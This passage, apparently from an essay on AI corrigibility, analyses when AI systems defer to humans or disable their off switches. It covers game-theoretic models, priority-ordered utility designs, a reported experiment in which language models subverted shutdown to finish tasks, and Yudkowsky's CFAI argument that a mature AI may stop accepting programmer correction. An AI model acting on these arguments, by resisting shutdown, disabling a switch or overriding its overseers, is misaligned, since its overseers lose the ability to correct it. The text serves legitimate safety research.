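If the AI always waits, the user should refuse on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is +2. Their overall average is then 1. They do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits only when it has modern code. Legacy code then gives 3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0, while modern code gives 0 on version 1.0, where she refuses it, and 5 on version 2.0. The average rises to 7/4, the best they can achieve without talking to each other, so a well-informed, well-meaning AI bypasses a rational user half of the time.

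Garber and colleagues proved that the AI can always wait if the human already has all the relevant information in the AI's observations, and that it never needs to wait if her observations add nothing to the AI's. Between these extremes, they found cases where the AI defers less when the human learns more.

In one, the operating system has three versions, and the AI has code of type A or type B:

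| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the user can see only the first digit of her version number, the best plan is for the AI always to wait. She agrees if she has version 2.0 and refuses otherwise, and the average payoff is 1. If she can see the whole number, the best plan is for the AI to run code A without asking and wait only with code B, which she refuses only if she has version 1.0. The average payoff rises to 4/3. Her extra knowledge makes her a better judge of code B, but the AI can use this only by running code A without asking, because if it waited with both types, she couldn't tell which one she was approving.

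Communication can solve the problem if the AI can tell the user everything it has observed. In the first example, it would only need to say which code it has. It could then leave every decision to her, and they would earn 2 on average. But if an AI had far more information than a person, it could pass on only part of it, and Garber and colleagues found that partial communication can make matters worse. They built games in which allowing the AI one additional message changes its best policy from always waiting to hardly ever waiting.

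They also considered a human who draws no conclusions from the AI's decision to ask her. Giving her more information can then lower the payoff for both players, so the AI may have a reason to keep her less informed.

Garber and colleagues proved that such games exist but did not prove that they are common. Their games last for only one decision, and the AI disables its switch only when doing so benefits the user on average. This behaviour becomes dangerous when the AI's model is wrong. Suppose that running legacy code on version 2.0 wipes the user's files and is worth −20, but the AI still believes it is worth −1. It runs the legacy code without asking, and the average payoff is −3. If it had always waited, a user who knew the true payoffs would have refused every time and lost nothing. People couldn't tell from the disabled switch alone that the AI's model was wrong, because in the original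 example an AI with a correct model disables it too.

### An AI that does not want the information

All of these models assume that the AI values what it could learn from people. Neth (2025) questions this assumption in the philosophy paper *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. He argues that an AI might not defer because it might not value learning, and even if it does, it might not be certain to learn people's actual preferences.

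The earlier example of the photographer shows how a coherent agent could refuse free information. He earns 10 from a trip on a fine day and −6 on a wet one, with a 60 per cent chance of fine weather. Suppose he is cautious and doesn't just maximise expected utility. He values a choice by starting from its worst result and adding each improvement, multiplied by the square of the probability that he will do at least that well. Squaring makes unlikely gains count for less. Without a forecast, he values the trip at −6 + 16 × 0.6² = −0.24, so he stays at home.

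He can now listen to a free forecast from the station that is right six times in ten. If it predicts fine weather, his probability rises to 0.69, he values the trip at about 1.7, and he goes. Before he listens, though, the plan of going only if the forecast is fine gives him a 36 per cent chance of a good trip, a 48 per cent chance of staying at home and a 16 per cent chance of getting wet. By his rule the plan is worth −6 + 6 × 0.84² + 10 × 0.36², or about −0.47. Staying at home without listening is worth 0, so he chooses not to listen.

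A robot with the same attitude would switch itself off rather than consult a human who judged this badly, which is wasteful but safe. The result is more worrying if shutdown is the option with the uncertain payoff. If carrying on is worth 0 for certain, while being switched off is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −6 otherwise, the robot disables the switch so that the human cannot decide, even if its beliefs about her are correct.

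Designers could respond by building the kind of AI the Berkeley researchers assume, one that maximises expected utility, but this doesn't answer Neth's second reason. Such an AI values a press of the switch only as far as it expects the press to reflect what people want, and the AI in the opening example didn't expect that. Neth's argument doesn't show that refusal is likely, but it does show that deference depends on how the AI decides and learns as well as on its uncertainty.

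### Which failures a wider prior would repair

Defenders of goal uncertainty tend to treat misspecification as one problem with one remedy, which is to give more possibilities some probability. The remedy suits some of these failures much better than others:

| What goes wrong | Effect on deference | What would repair it |
|---|---|---|
| The prior leaves out the possibility of harm | It never starts | A small probability of harm |
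| The model lacks a feature that people care about | It ends too soon | Extra features |
| The reward function contains a sign error | It never starts | A prior that allows for that error |
| The model treats two different actions as one | It ends after the trial period | A model that distinguishes them |
| The AI reads indecision as error | It ends too soon | A better account of how people choose |
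| Each side has private information | It never starts in some situations | Fuller communication |
| The AI doesn't value information | It may never start | A different way of making decisions |

Even in the first case, a wider prior may only delay the failure, because an AI with a wrong model of behaviour can start with the right answer and abandon it as it observes people, like the one that watched Alexander delete his drafts. Suppose the AI in the opening example starts with a 5 per cent probability that the action is worth −20, which is enough to make it wait. If it wrongly assumes that each thing it sees people do is twice as likely when the action is good, two observations cut that probability to 1.3 per cent. This is below the 1.6 per cent threshold, so the AI disables the switch.

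Adding possibilities is still worthwhile, because Milli and colleagues found that a model with too many features does far less damage than one with too few. But an AI that defers because it is uncertain needs a good prior, a good model of human behaviour and a human whose decisions are informative. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, likewise expects an uncertain agent to prefer deference only if it is well calibrated and people are rational enough. Some researchers have therefore looked for a reason to defer that doesn't depend on what the AI believes about people.

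### Putting deference first

In a December 2025 paper, Benavoli and colleagues propose giving shutdown instructions strict priority. The AI first compares its options by whether they comply with the instruction, and considers its task only to break ties, so no amount of success at the task can outweigh disobedience. Ordinary utility functions can't express such a priority, because any finite penalty for disobedience is smaller than some possible gain. The AI's preference between shutting down and carrying on must also depend on which one it is told to do.

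Developers can't establish this priority just by writing it down. Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which several language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most of the models resisted shutdown more often when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, even though the system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions and should normally take precedence.

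Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes a more detailed ordering. His AI has five separate utility functions, which he calls heads. In order of importance, they reward it for waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding large or irreversible effects, and doing its task. The AI multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results, with the weights far enough apart for safety to come first.

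Suppose the weights are 110, 100, 60, 50 and 1, and the task's value is always between −20 and 20. The first head gives +1 for waiting and −1 for acting at once, so waiting scores 220 more on that head. Lying instead of telling the truth can change the total by at most 120, the effects on the world by 50 and the task by 40. These add up to 210, so no combination of them can make acting without approval score higher than waiting.

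This AI would wait in the opening example. It would still believe that acting was worth 0.3 more than waiting, but it would gain 220 from waiting. The human would stop it nineteen times in twenty, even though the AI would be sure she was making a mistake. The AI doesn't need to be uncertain, trust her judgement or expect to learn anything from her, so the problem of fully updated deference doesn't arise. Nayebi proved that the AI always waits in a one-step version of the game with private information, and notes that it therefore avoids the reversals that Garber and colleagues found.

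The drawback is that people have to approve everything, including actions the AI understands better than they do. When a robot was 99 per cent sure of an action and the human erred 5 per cent of the time, waiting for approval reduced the value of each decision by an average of 0.305. That loss may be worth accepting for protection against a faulty model. But Nayebi also proved that accepting correction and doing good are logically independent, so an AI that always waits for approval can still do harm if people approve the wrong things. To show that his design benefits people, he has to assume that they switch the AI off whenever their evidence suggests its action would do harm.

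The finite weights become a problem once the AI can choose among many actions to propose. With the weights above, making the switch 1 per cent less reliable would lose only 1 point under the second head, which a modest gain at the task could outweigh. Strict priority would prevent such trades, but the AI would then give up any amount of useful work to make the switch very slightly more reliable.

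Developers would also have to train the heads, and the trained heads would have errors. In the one-step game, Nayebi shows that the chance of a failure rises at most in proportion to the errors in the heads and in the AI's planning. He offers a similar guarantee for an AI that acts over many steps and creates other agents, but its conditions are extremely restrictive. His theorem requires each safety margin to be larger than 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weighted maximum scores, where γ is the value of a reward one step later as a fraction of its value now. The margin for avoiding large effects can't exceed that head's own weight, which his other conditions keep below two-ninths of the sum. Together these requirements force γ below 0.1, so the AI must value a reward one step later less than a tenth as much as the same reward now.

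Even then, the bound on the probability of failure multiplies the errors by more than a billion after ten steps. The accompanying guarantee of benefit to people is weaker still, because it holds only if the AI's task score is the highest possible at every step and there is no error. Nayebi's one-step proof is therefore much stronger evidence for his approach than his many-step proof.

Nayebi's design also leaves Carey's problem of confused actions unsolved. The first head rewards the AI for whatever it has learned to recognise as waiting for approval. If the AI can't tell a person's real approval from something that merely resembles it, the head's weight of 110 will make it strongly favour the wrong behaviour. Nayebi accepts that his framework turns the remaining safety problem into one of training accurate heads with enough data. Developers would still have to teach the AI accurately what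 counts as deference, honesty and a large effect, though this is probably easier than teaching it everything people want.

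## Whether the 2001 design already contained the flaw

MIRI's objection to assistance games applies to any design that meets three conditions: the AI accepts correction only because correction gives it information; it can eventually get that information elsewhere, or become a better judge than the people correcting it; and the goal it ends up with may differ from what people want. If the third condition is false, the AI stops deferring but does no harm. CFAI added several layers on top of its uncertain goals, and any of them might have made one of the conditions false.

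### Why the AI would accept safeguards

Yudkowsky didn't think anyone could force a self-modifying AI to accept correction, even by changing its source code. He argued that a mature AI would treat a line of code only as evidence that somebody once thought it should have that line. Writing a craving for ice cream into the code would work only if typing "I think you should have a craving for ice cream" would have worked just as well. An AI that saw no good reason for the craving would remove it.

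Safeguards therefore need the AI's consent. Yudkowsky called the cooperation he hoped for "unity of will". He expected an AI to judge itself as it would anyone else, unlike people, who argue about who deserves trust because they each favour themselves. If a Friendly AI inspected a new, untested AI, it would probably recommend safeguards, so it should recommend them for itself too when it inspected its own code. It would accept a safeguard that slightly hindered a sound AI and greatly hindered a faulty one, as long as it thought it was likely enough to be faulty.

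This consent depends on the AI's doubt about itself, not on doubt about what Friendliness is. An AI could be certain of its goal and still want protection against a fault in its own reasoning. But evidence can reduce an AI's doubt about itself too. The toy AI kept its off switch in case its learning rule had a hidden flaw, but it would have disabled the switch if it had put the chance of a flaw below 1/71, or about 1.4 per cent. Its prior kept that probability from falling, whereas the AI in CFAI is supposed to revise its opinion of itself as it matures.

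Ethical injunctions look more durable, because the AI keeps them without exceptions. They exist because the AI is more likely to break them by mistake than with good cause. Yudkowsky's main example forbids the AI to conceal its thoughts from its programmers. But he could easily imagine wanting an AI far more intelligent than himself to hide something from him, so the injunction had to lapse at some point. The difficulty was that a young AI that considers itself intelligent enough to ignore the injunction has probably gone wrong. He proposed writing the exception into the rule, so that the AI could ignore it after reaching transhuman intelligence "plus a healthy margin of error". He thought this was probably safe because an AI, unlike a person, would not be tempted to overrate itself when the rule became inconvenient.

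He also admitted that an AI that had already gone wrong might not care about injunctions, so they were mainly useful for preparing safeguards beforehand.

The AI cooperates with its programmers because it believes it is "more likely to reach correct supergoal content" with them than alone. Yudkowsky didn't expect a mature AI's 0.2 per cent doubt about its programmers to end the cooperation, because he hoped the AI would put the chance of its own self-enclosing delusion above 2 per cent. On those figures, the AI should trust the programmers' judgement over its own. But if long testing brought its estimate of its own delusion down to 0.1 per cent, it should trust its own judgement over theirs, and the programmers couldn't change that by insisting that they were reliable.

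The comparison could reverse much sooner if the AI caught the programmers in a basic lie. Yudkowsky thought the AI's next step would then depend on whether it had learned anything about its goal from a source it still trusted. In a footnote, he suggested that CFAI might be such a source, as long as the Singularity Institute had no part in the lie.

So the AI in CFAI has more reasons to accept correction than the robot in an assistance game, which consults people only to learn their reward. But each of these reasons is a belief about who is likely to be right, and further evidence could change it.

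### How the AI could learn to do without its programmers

An AI with no other source of information will follow people it hardly trusts. Yudkowsky joked about an AI that runs the solar system and gives its programmers only a 1 per cent chance of being right, but "has absolutely nothing else to do". It would behave just like an AI that trusted them. This depends on the AI having no other source of information, and most of CFAI's later layers give it one.

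The most important are what he called shapers, the causes behind people's moral beliefs. Suppose somebody proposes that the AI give only half weight to requests from people whose surnames begin with "p", on the grounds that they are responsible for 90 per cent of all mime performances. Most people would reject this because they believe that everyone counts equally. That belief comes from a more general habit of demanding that any special treatment be justified by some special fact about the person. Both the belief and the habit are shapers. An AI that learned them, rather than just the verdict on surnames, could work out what people would say about cases nobody had mentioned.

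The AI could also correct its programmers. If a programmer accepted the argument about mimes, the AI could adopt his requirement that the conclusion rest on a relevant fact, find that the claimed fact was false, and reject the conclusion by his own standards. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to correct mistakes its programmers hadn't noticed, including beliefs they held only because they had rationalised something convenient.

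People can't always say why they believe something, so CFAI also has anchors, which are judgements that the AI accepts provisionally while it looks for causes it doesn't yet know. For example, a programmer might tell the AI that some action is wrong and support this with a bad argument. After refuting the argument, the AI keeps the judgement for the time being, because the programmer may have had a better reason that he failed to put into words. It can look for that reason by questioning him or by drawing on what it knows about people. Yudkowsky added that a superintelligence could, in theory, scan the programmer's brain without harming him and find every cause of the belief.

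Yudkowsky mentioned the scan mainly to show that an anchor refers to a physical fact, and he didn't propose it as a plan. But the scan would still let the AI learn what the programmer knows without leaving any decision to him, and MIRI's objection depends on that possibility. Arbital's later example of an AI that takes its programmers apart to study them illustrates the same problem.

Even the traffic-control AI from the earlier comparison shows a little independence. If, after thousands of instructions to send vehicles at 40 miles per hour, its programmer said with a stated confidence of only 0.001 per cent that the next vehicle should go at 39, the AI would still assign 40 a higher probability.

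The AI's independence becomes complete once it has grown to understand its programmers well enough to anticipate everything they might tell it. Yudkowsky called this point the "Bayesian Boundary". After that, hearing them say it adds almost no information. In the example with 100,000 possible worlds, if the AI can work out beforehand that the programmer will call action X unFriendly, its confidence in X falls to about 0.1 per cent before he speaks and stays there afterwards, so it gains nothing by waiting for him.

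Yudkowsky thought such an AI would still carry out any instruction its programmers would have given for valid reasons, without having to hear it. But the AI decides which reasons are valid. He also expected nearly all injunctions and anchors to break down beyond the boundary, and wrote that this was "not cause for alarm", because they existed to compensate for stupidity and error. This is very close to the problem of fully updated deference, but in 2001 he described it as a normal stage of the AI's development.

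His account of the boundary doesn't consider an AI that foresees crossing it and resists correction in advance. But one of his safeguards, which he called controlled ascent, is relevant to that case. Under it, an AI that suddenly begins to improve very fast slows down so that its programmers can catch up. In his example, a system normally makes 1,000 improvements a day. When 50,000 have accumulated unchecked, it stops improving itself and calls the programmers. If the count still reaches 51,000, it saves its state and shuts down.

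A simple counter would be enough to make a primitive AI pause its self-improvement and wait for its programmers, but a more mature AI would have to agree with the reason for pausing. Yudkowsky suggested telling the AI explicitly that it was too uncertain about its programmers' guidance to simulate them, so that it wouldn't predict their corrections and carry on without them. But he thought this kind of controlled ascent was possible only until the AI crossed the Bayesian Boundary, and that a permanent delay was "probably impossible to justify" in any sound goal system.

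### Where the AI's goals would end up

Yudkowsky saw the AI's independence as the purpose of the design. He wanted an AI that would do the Friendly thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was. He hoped to create what he called a Transition Guide, the first mind well beyond human level, which would have to decide how to use its power and whether to acquire more. The AI, rather than its programmers, would decide, for instance, whether to become a kind of operating system for the solar system and prevent people from harming one another. Yudkowsky wrote that it must be "complete, and independent", because nobody knew what it would face. By that standard, an AI that still needed its programmers' approval would be unfinished.

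To avoid ending up with its programmers' goals, the AI needs some other basis for its own. Yudkowsky thought of a person as having three layers. The bottom layer consists of the complex traits that nearly all humans share. The middle layer consists of abilities and emotions that vary in strength from person to person, and the top layer consists of the beliefs and other learned patterns that make up a personality. The AI was to trace morality back to the two lower layers and keep nothing that came only from its programmers' personalities. It would then combine the shared traits of all humanity. Selfish wishes would tend to cancel out, since each person's would favor someone different, while altruistic wishes would reinforce one another.

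Suppose a hundred people each have 100 points of concern to give. Each keeps 80 for themselves and divides the other 20 equally among all hundred people, themselves included. Everyone then receives 80 points from themselves and 0.2 from each of the hundred, for a total of 100. The combined result treats everyone equally, even though each person is selfish.

Shared prejudices don't cancel in this way. If ninety of the hundred leave the other ten out when they divide their 20 points, the ninety receive 102 points each and the ten receive 82. Yudkowsky relied on shapers to deal with such cases, since the AI could discover that the prejudice rested on a false belief or a rationalisation. That works only if the AI has learned to recognise the kind of error involved. If all humans shared a moral error that rested on no false belief the AI could find, the error would become part of the AI's goal.

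Yudkowsky hoped that all well-made AIs would arrive at a single answer, but he was prepared to accept "sufficient" convergence. The result had to agree with human judgement at least where nearly everybody agrees. (He guessed that 95 per cent of people would object to exterminating humanity to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem.) It should carry no more risk than a human who became superintelligent. Any remaining differences between possible outcomes had to matter far less to any individual than what everyone stood to gain.

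He offered no evidence that an AI built to his design would meet these requirements, and called his conclusion that it could handle any moral problem a human could "still very tentative". He also thought that convergence depended on the AI starting with some correct content, including an approval of altruism and a dislike of circular arguments. Later writers called the range of starting points that lead to convergence a basin of attraction. An AI that started outside the basin could end up with the wrong goal, and would then be safe only if people could still change the rule by which it judged its goals.

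### Whether programmers could change the rule itself

According to Arbital, an uncertain AI is unsure which goal its rule supports but never doubts the rule itself. Yudkowsky had tried to make the rule open to doubt with causal validity semantics. In this design, the AI sees its goals, its code and its standards of judgement as effects of a chain of causes that runs back through its programmers' intentions. It follows the principle that an effect cannot be more valid than its cause. If it finds that some part of itself came from a slip or a misconception, that part loses its authority, even if it is the part that evaluates the AI's goals. The AI then tries to become what its programmers should have built.

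He meant this to apply to the layer itself. If programmers decided that they should never have given the AI causal validity semantics, they could tell it that, and ideally it would rewrite itself to match.

The 2001 design copes better than the agents that MIRI criticised when programmers write the rule about snow, staples and paperclips backwards. An AI with causal validity semantics would notice that they meant one thing and typed another, and would let them swap staples and paperclips. It could repair Carey's sign error in the same way. The AI that Yudkowsky described in 2001 was also supposed to notice a missing line of code and ask for it, whereas the one he imagined in 2022 would refuse to let its programmers restore the line.

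But the AI still has to decide which causes are valid. Suppose its designers want it to follow what they would intend after careful reflection, but mistakenly build it to follow whatever they intended on the day they finished the code. Ten years later they discover the mistake and ask it to change. The AI consults their intentions from that day, finds that they did not include this change, and refuses. The error is in the part of the AI that recognises errors, which the AI also uses to judge every proposed repair.

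Yudkowsky saw that the design was circular, but he thought some circularity might be unavoidable because the goal system as a whole evaluates each of its parts. He relied on a core that "wants to be Friendly", which could tolerate and correct any number of surface errors. The principle that an effect cannot be more valid than its cause raised another problem. The chain of causes goes back to a time before life, when nothing was valid, so the principle, taken strictly, would invalidate everything, including itself. He had a tentative way around this but admitted he was "still slightly shaky on this part".

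Yudkowsky did consider what would happen if the AI lost its reasons for wanting anything. Ideally, an injunction it had adopted earlier would then lead it to shut down in an orderly way. This sensible default doesn't require the AI to expect any information from its programmers. But it takes effect only when the AI has no goal left, and MIRI worries about an AI that has a wrong goal and no doubts about it.

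### Aileen and the horrified programmers

A year after Yudkowsky published CFAI, someone on a mailing list asked which assumptions his theory depended on and how they might fail. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: QUES: CFAI +*, answered with an imaginary conversation to explain how an AI might recognise a fault in its own foundations. In it, a programmer and an AI called Aileen discuss the AIs in CFAI that wanted to turn the universe into copies of their programmer.

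The programmer points out that the people in those stories are horrified, while the AIs cannot understand what is missing. Aileen should therefore treat horrified programmers as a sign that something has gone wrong in its design. It shouldn't make avoiding their horror a goal, because the horror could be misplaced. If selfish programmers built an AI to rule the world, and it became altruistic as it grew wiser, they would be horrified, but the AI would be right to continue. Those programmers would change their minds if they became more intelligent, whereas the people in the stories would not.

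Aileen asks whether the principle of trusting horrified programmers will hold indefinitely. The programmer says it won't, but that Aileen should assume it holds a little longer than seems necessary, to get safely through its childhood. His main reason, as in CFAI, is that somebody can probably fix the mistake later if Aileen wrongly goes along with the programmers, but perhaps not if it wrongly refuses.

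Suppose the first mistake does 1 unit of harm and the second does 1,000. Aileen should then refuse only if it is more than 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9 per cent, confident of being right. If, for extra safety, it counts a wrongful refusal as twice as harmful, the threshold rises to 99.95 per cent. With a threshold this high, Aileen could learn a good deal and still defer, but it would eventually stop.

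Aileen notes that the AIs in the stories made errors that followed from the foundations of their reasoning. If Aileen had the same kind of fault, its own foundations would override the advice about horrified programmers, and it would believe it was right. Aileen can help build safeguards beforehand, but it can't be sure of acting correctly when the time comes.

The programmer first suggests that any statement might be false, because the world might have come into existence five minutes ago, complete with false memories. Aileen finds that this makes only a small difference, since such a general doubt doesn't favour the programmers' opinion over its own. Arbital's pages make much the same point about an AI that suspects some error but can't say what it is. So Yudkowsky had already seen in 2002 that uncertainty alone wouldn't produce the deference he wanted.

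The programmer's second suggestion, which Aileen accepts, works better. All of Aileen's reasoning depends on its programmers' intentions. If it can see that they have made a real mistake, it will probably still be able to see the mistake after cooperating for a while, and can correct it then.

But the argument fails when the programmers want to change the part of Aileen that recognises mistakes, because after the change Aileen might not notice that they had been wrong. If wrongly accepting the change would also mean a loss of 1,000, Aileen should refuse once it is more than 50 per cent confident that it is right. Yudkowsky had noted in CFAI that disagreements between an AI and its programmers would become apparent when the programmers attempted changes "which could permanently impair Friendliness". Replacing the AI's rule for judging its goals is such a change if the AI thinks the existing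 rule is correct.

Aileen itself reaches the related conclusion that if the programmers try to win its agreement by contradicting what they taught it about recognising mistakes, they are probably wrong, and going along with them would probably do lasting damage. The programmer agrees. This rule is a reasonable defence against programmers who have become dishonest. But honest programmers who had taught Aileen the wrong way to recognise mistakes would also have to contradict their earlier teaching to correct that error.

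The programmer adds, however, that until Aileen has had much more practice, it should assume its design lacks something if the programmers are horrified, and should tell them so that they can change its foundations. For a young AI, then, the rule about revision does more than add another observation to update on, because it settles in advance whom to believe in a dispute and favours the programmers even when Aileen thinks they are wrong. But Aileen accepts the rule because of an argument about probabilities and consequences, which both it and the programmer expect to stop applying.

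Yudkowsky described the programmers' eventual loss of control as a sign of strength. He expected the AI to acquire so many overlapping ways of spotting errors that almost nothing could corrupt it. Programmers could at first test it by switching off nine-tenths of this content, but later the AI might not let them, and they would have to ask it to imagine the experiment instead. Its resistance would protect everyone if the content was good, but would leave the programmers unable to remove the content if it was bad.

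### What Yudkowsky said of the design later

In the same post, Yudkowsky wrote that he was tentatively ready to call CFAI "structurally inescapable". He believed that anything he could imagine going wrong would also look wrong to the AI, because it would think of him as a fallible programmer. He knew of no specific flaw he had left unfixed.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) revised his account of what the AI should aim at, describing the change as an update to the part of the theory that defines Friendliness. The paper's simplest example is a man called Fred who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, which is actually in box B. Someone who wants to help Fred will consider what he would have asked for if he had known. The AI was to do the same for humanity, working out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they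 wished to be.

This account makes more allowance for disagreement than CFAI did. Yudkowsky introduced the terms "spread", for wishes that nobody can predict, and "muddle", for wishes that contradict themselves. The AI should act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree strongly enough. A strong and clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60 per cent, and preventing something should take less agreement than bringing it about. If the wishes are too chaotic, a young AI leaves the problem and calls a programmer, suspends itself, or shuts down rather than guessing, so that the attempt fails "visibly and safely".

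This gives the AI a reason to stop that doesn't depend on what its programmers might tell it. But it stops only when it notices that people's wishes are in chaos, and an AI with a faulty method of extrapolation might find perfect agreement on something nobody wants.

Yudkowsky also wrote that the hardest problem, harder than defining Friendliness, was to design a framework for something that the AI would hold fixed while it rewrote itself and that would not lead to human extinction. An AI trained to make humans smile, for example, might cover the solar system with tiny smiling faces. In 2001 he had hoped that an AI could recover from mistakes in almost any part of its design, but by 2004 he treated the choice of what stays fixed as one that designers could get fatally wrong. Comparing the two texts suggests that he had lost some of his confidence in self-correction. He presented the update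 as a change to the definition of Friendliness, not as a retraction of the rest.

His later arguments about correction need the same care. The 2015 paper he wrote with Soares and colleagues discusses a hypothetical AI that learns what satisfies people, and in 2022 he was answering Russell. Both arguments also count against CFAI, since the AI it describes would accept correction for similar reasons and would lose those reasons in a similar way, but this is an inference from what he said about other designs.

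### Whether it was a flaw in 2001

The 2001 design openly included the loss of deference. Yudkowsky described the point at which programmers could tell the AI nothing new, expected his injunctions to lapse there, and gave his reasons for not worrying. CFAI was a plan for an AI that would accept correction early in its development and later act on its own judgement. He never offered it as a plan for an AI that people can always correct, and judged as one, it fails in the way MIRI later said such plans would.

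His lack of alarm makes most sense if he expected well-made AIs to converge on the right answer. If every careful team would end up with nearly the same Friendly AI, nobody loses anything when it stops accepting correction from its makers. This explanation fits most of the text, though he didn't believe that all possible minds would converge. He wrote that no argument would make an arbitrary intelligence adopt human purposes, and in his account convergence depended on what the programmers put in at the start.

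The Aileen conversation shows how much the design depended on the altruism the AI started with. Aileen asks what it should do if all humans became selfish as they grew more intelligent and agreed that future people had no value. The programmer says, very tentatively, that Aileen should defy them. Yudkowsky was therefore willing to overrule even a conclusion that all of humanity would converge on, if it conflicted with the AI's initial altruism. In that case, the AI's goal comes from its starting point and not from agreement among better-informed people. If the starting point was wrong, the AI would defend it against everyone for the same reasons.

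The serious weakness in CFAI was its assumption that programmers would know when the AI was ready to do without them. Yudkowsky took the danger seriously, writing that he would be "dreadfully, dreadfully nervous" during a controlled ascent. At best, he thought, the programmers would reach a point where they could think of no way to make the AI more Friendly and no feasible test that could be expected to reveal a remaining catastrophic error. But they could also reach that point because they were unable to imagine the error, and by the time it appeared, the AI might no longer have any reason to let them fix it.
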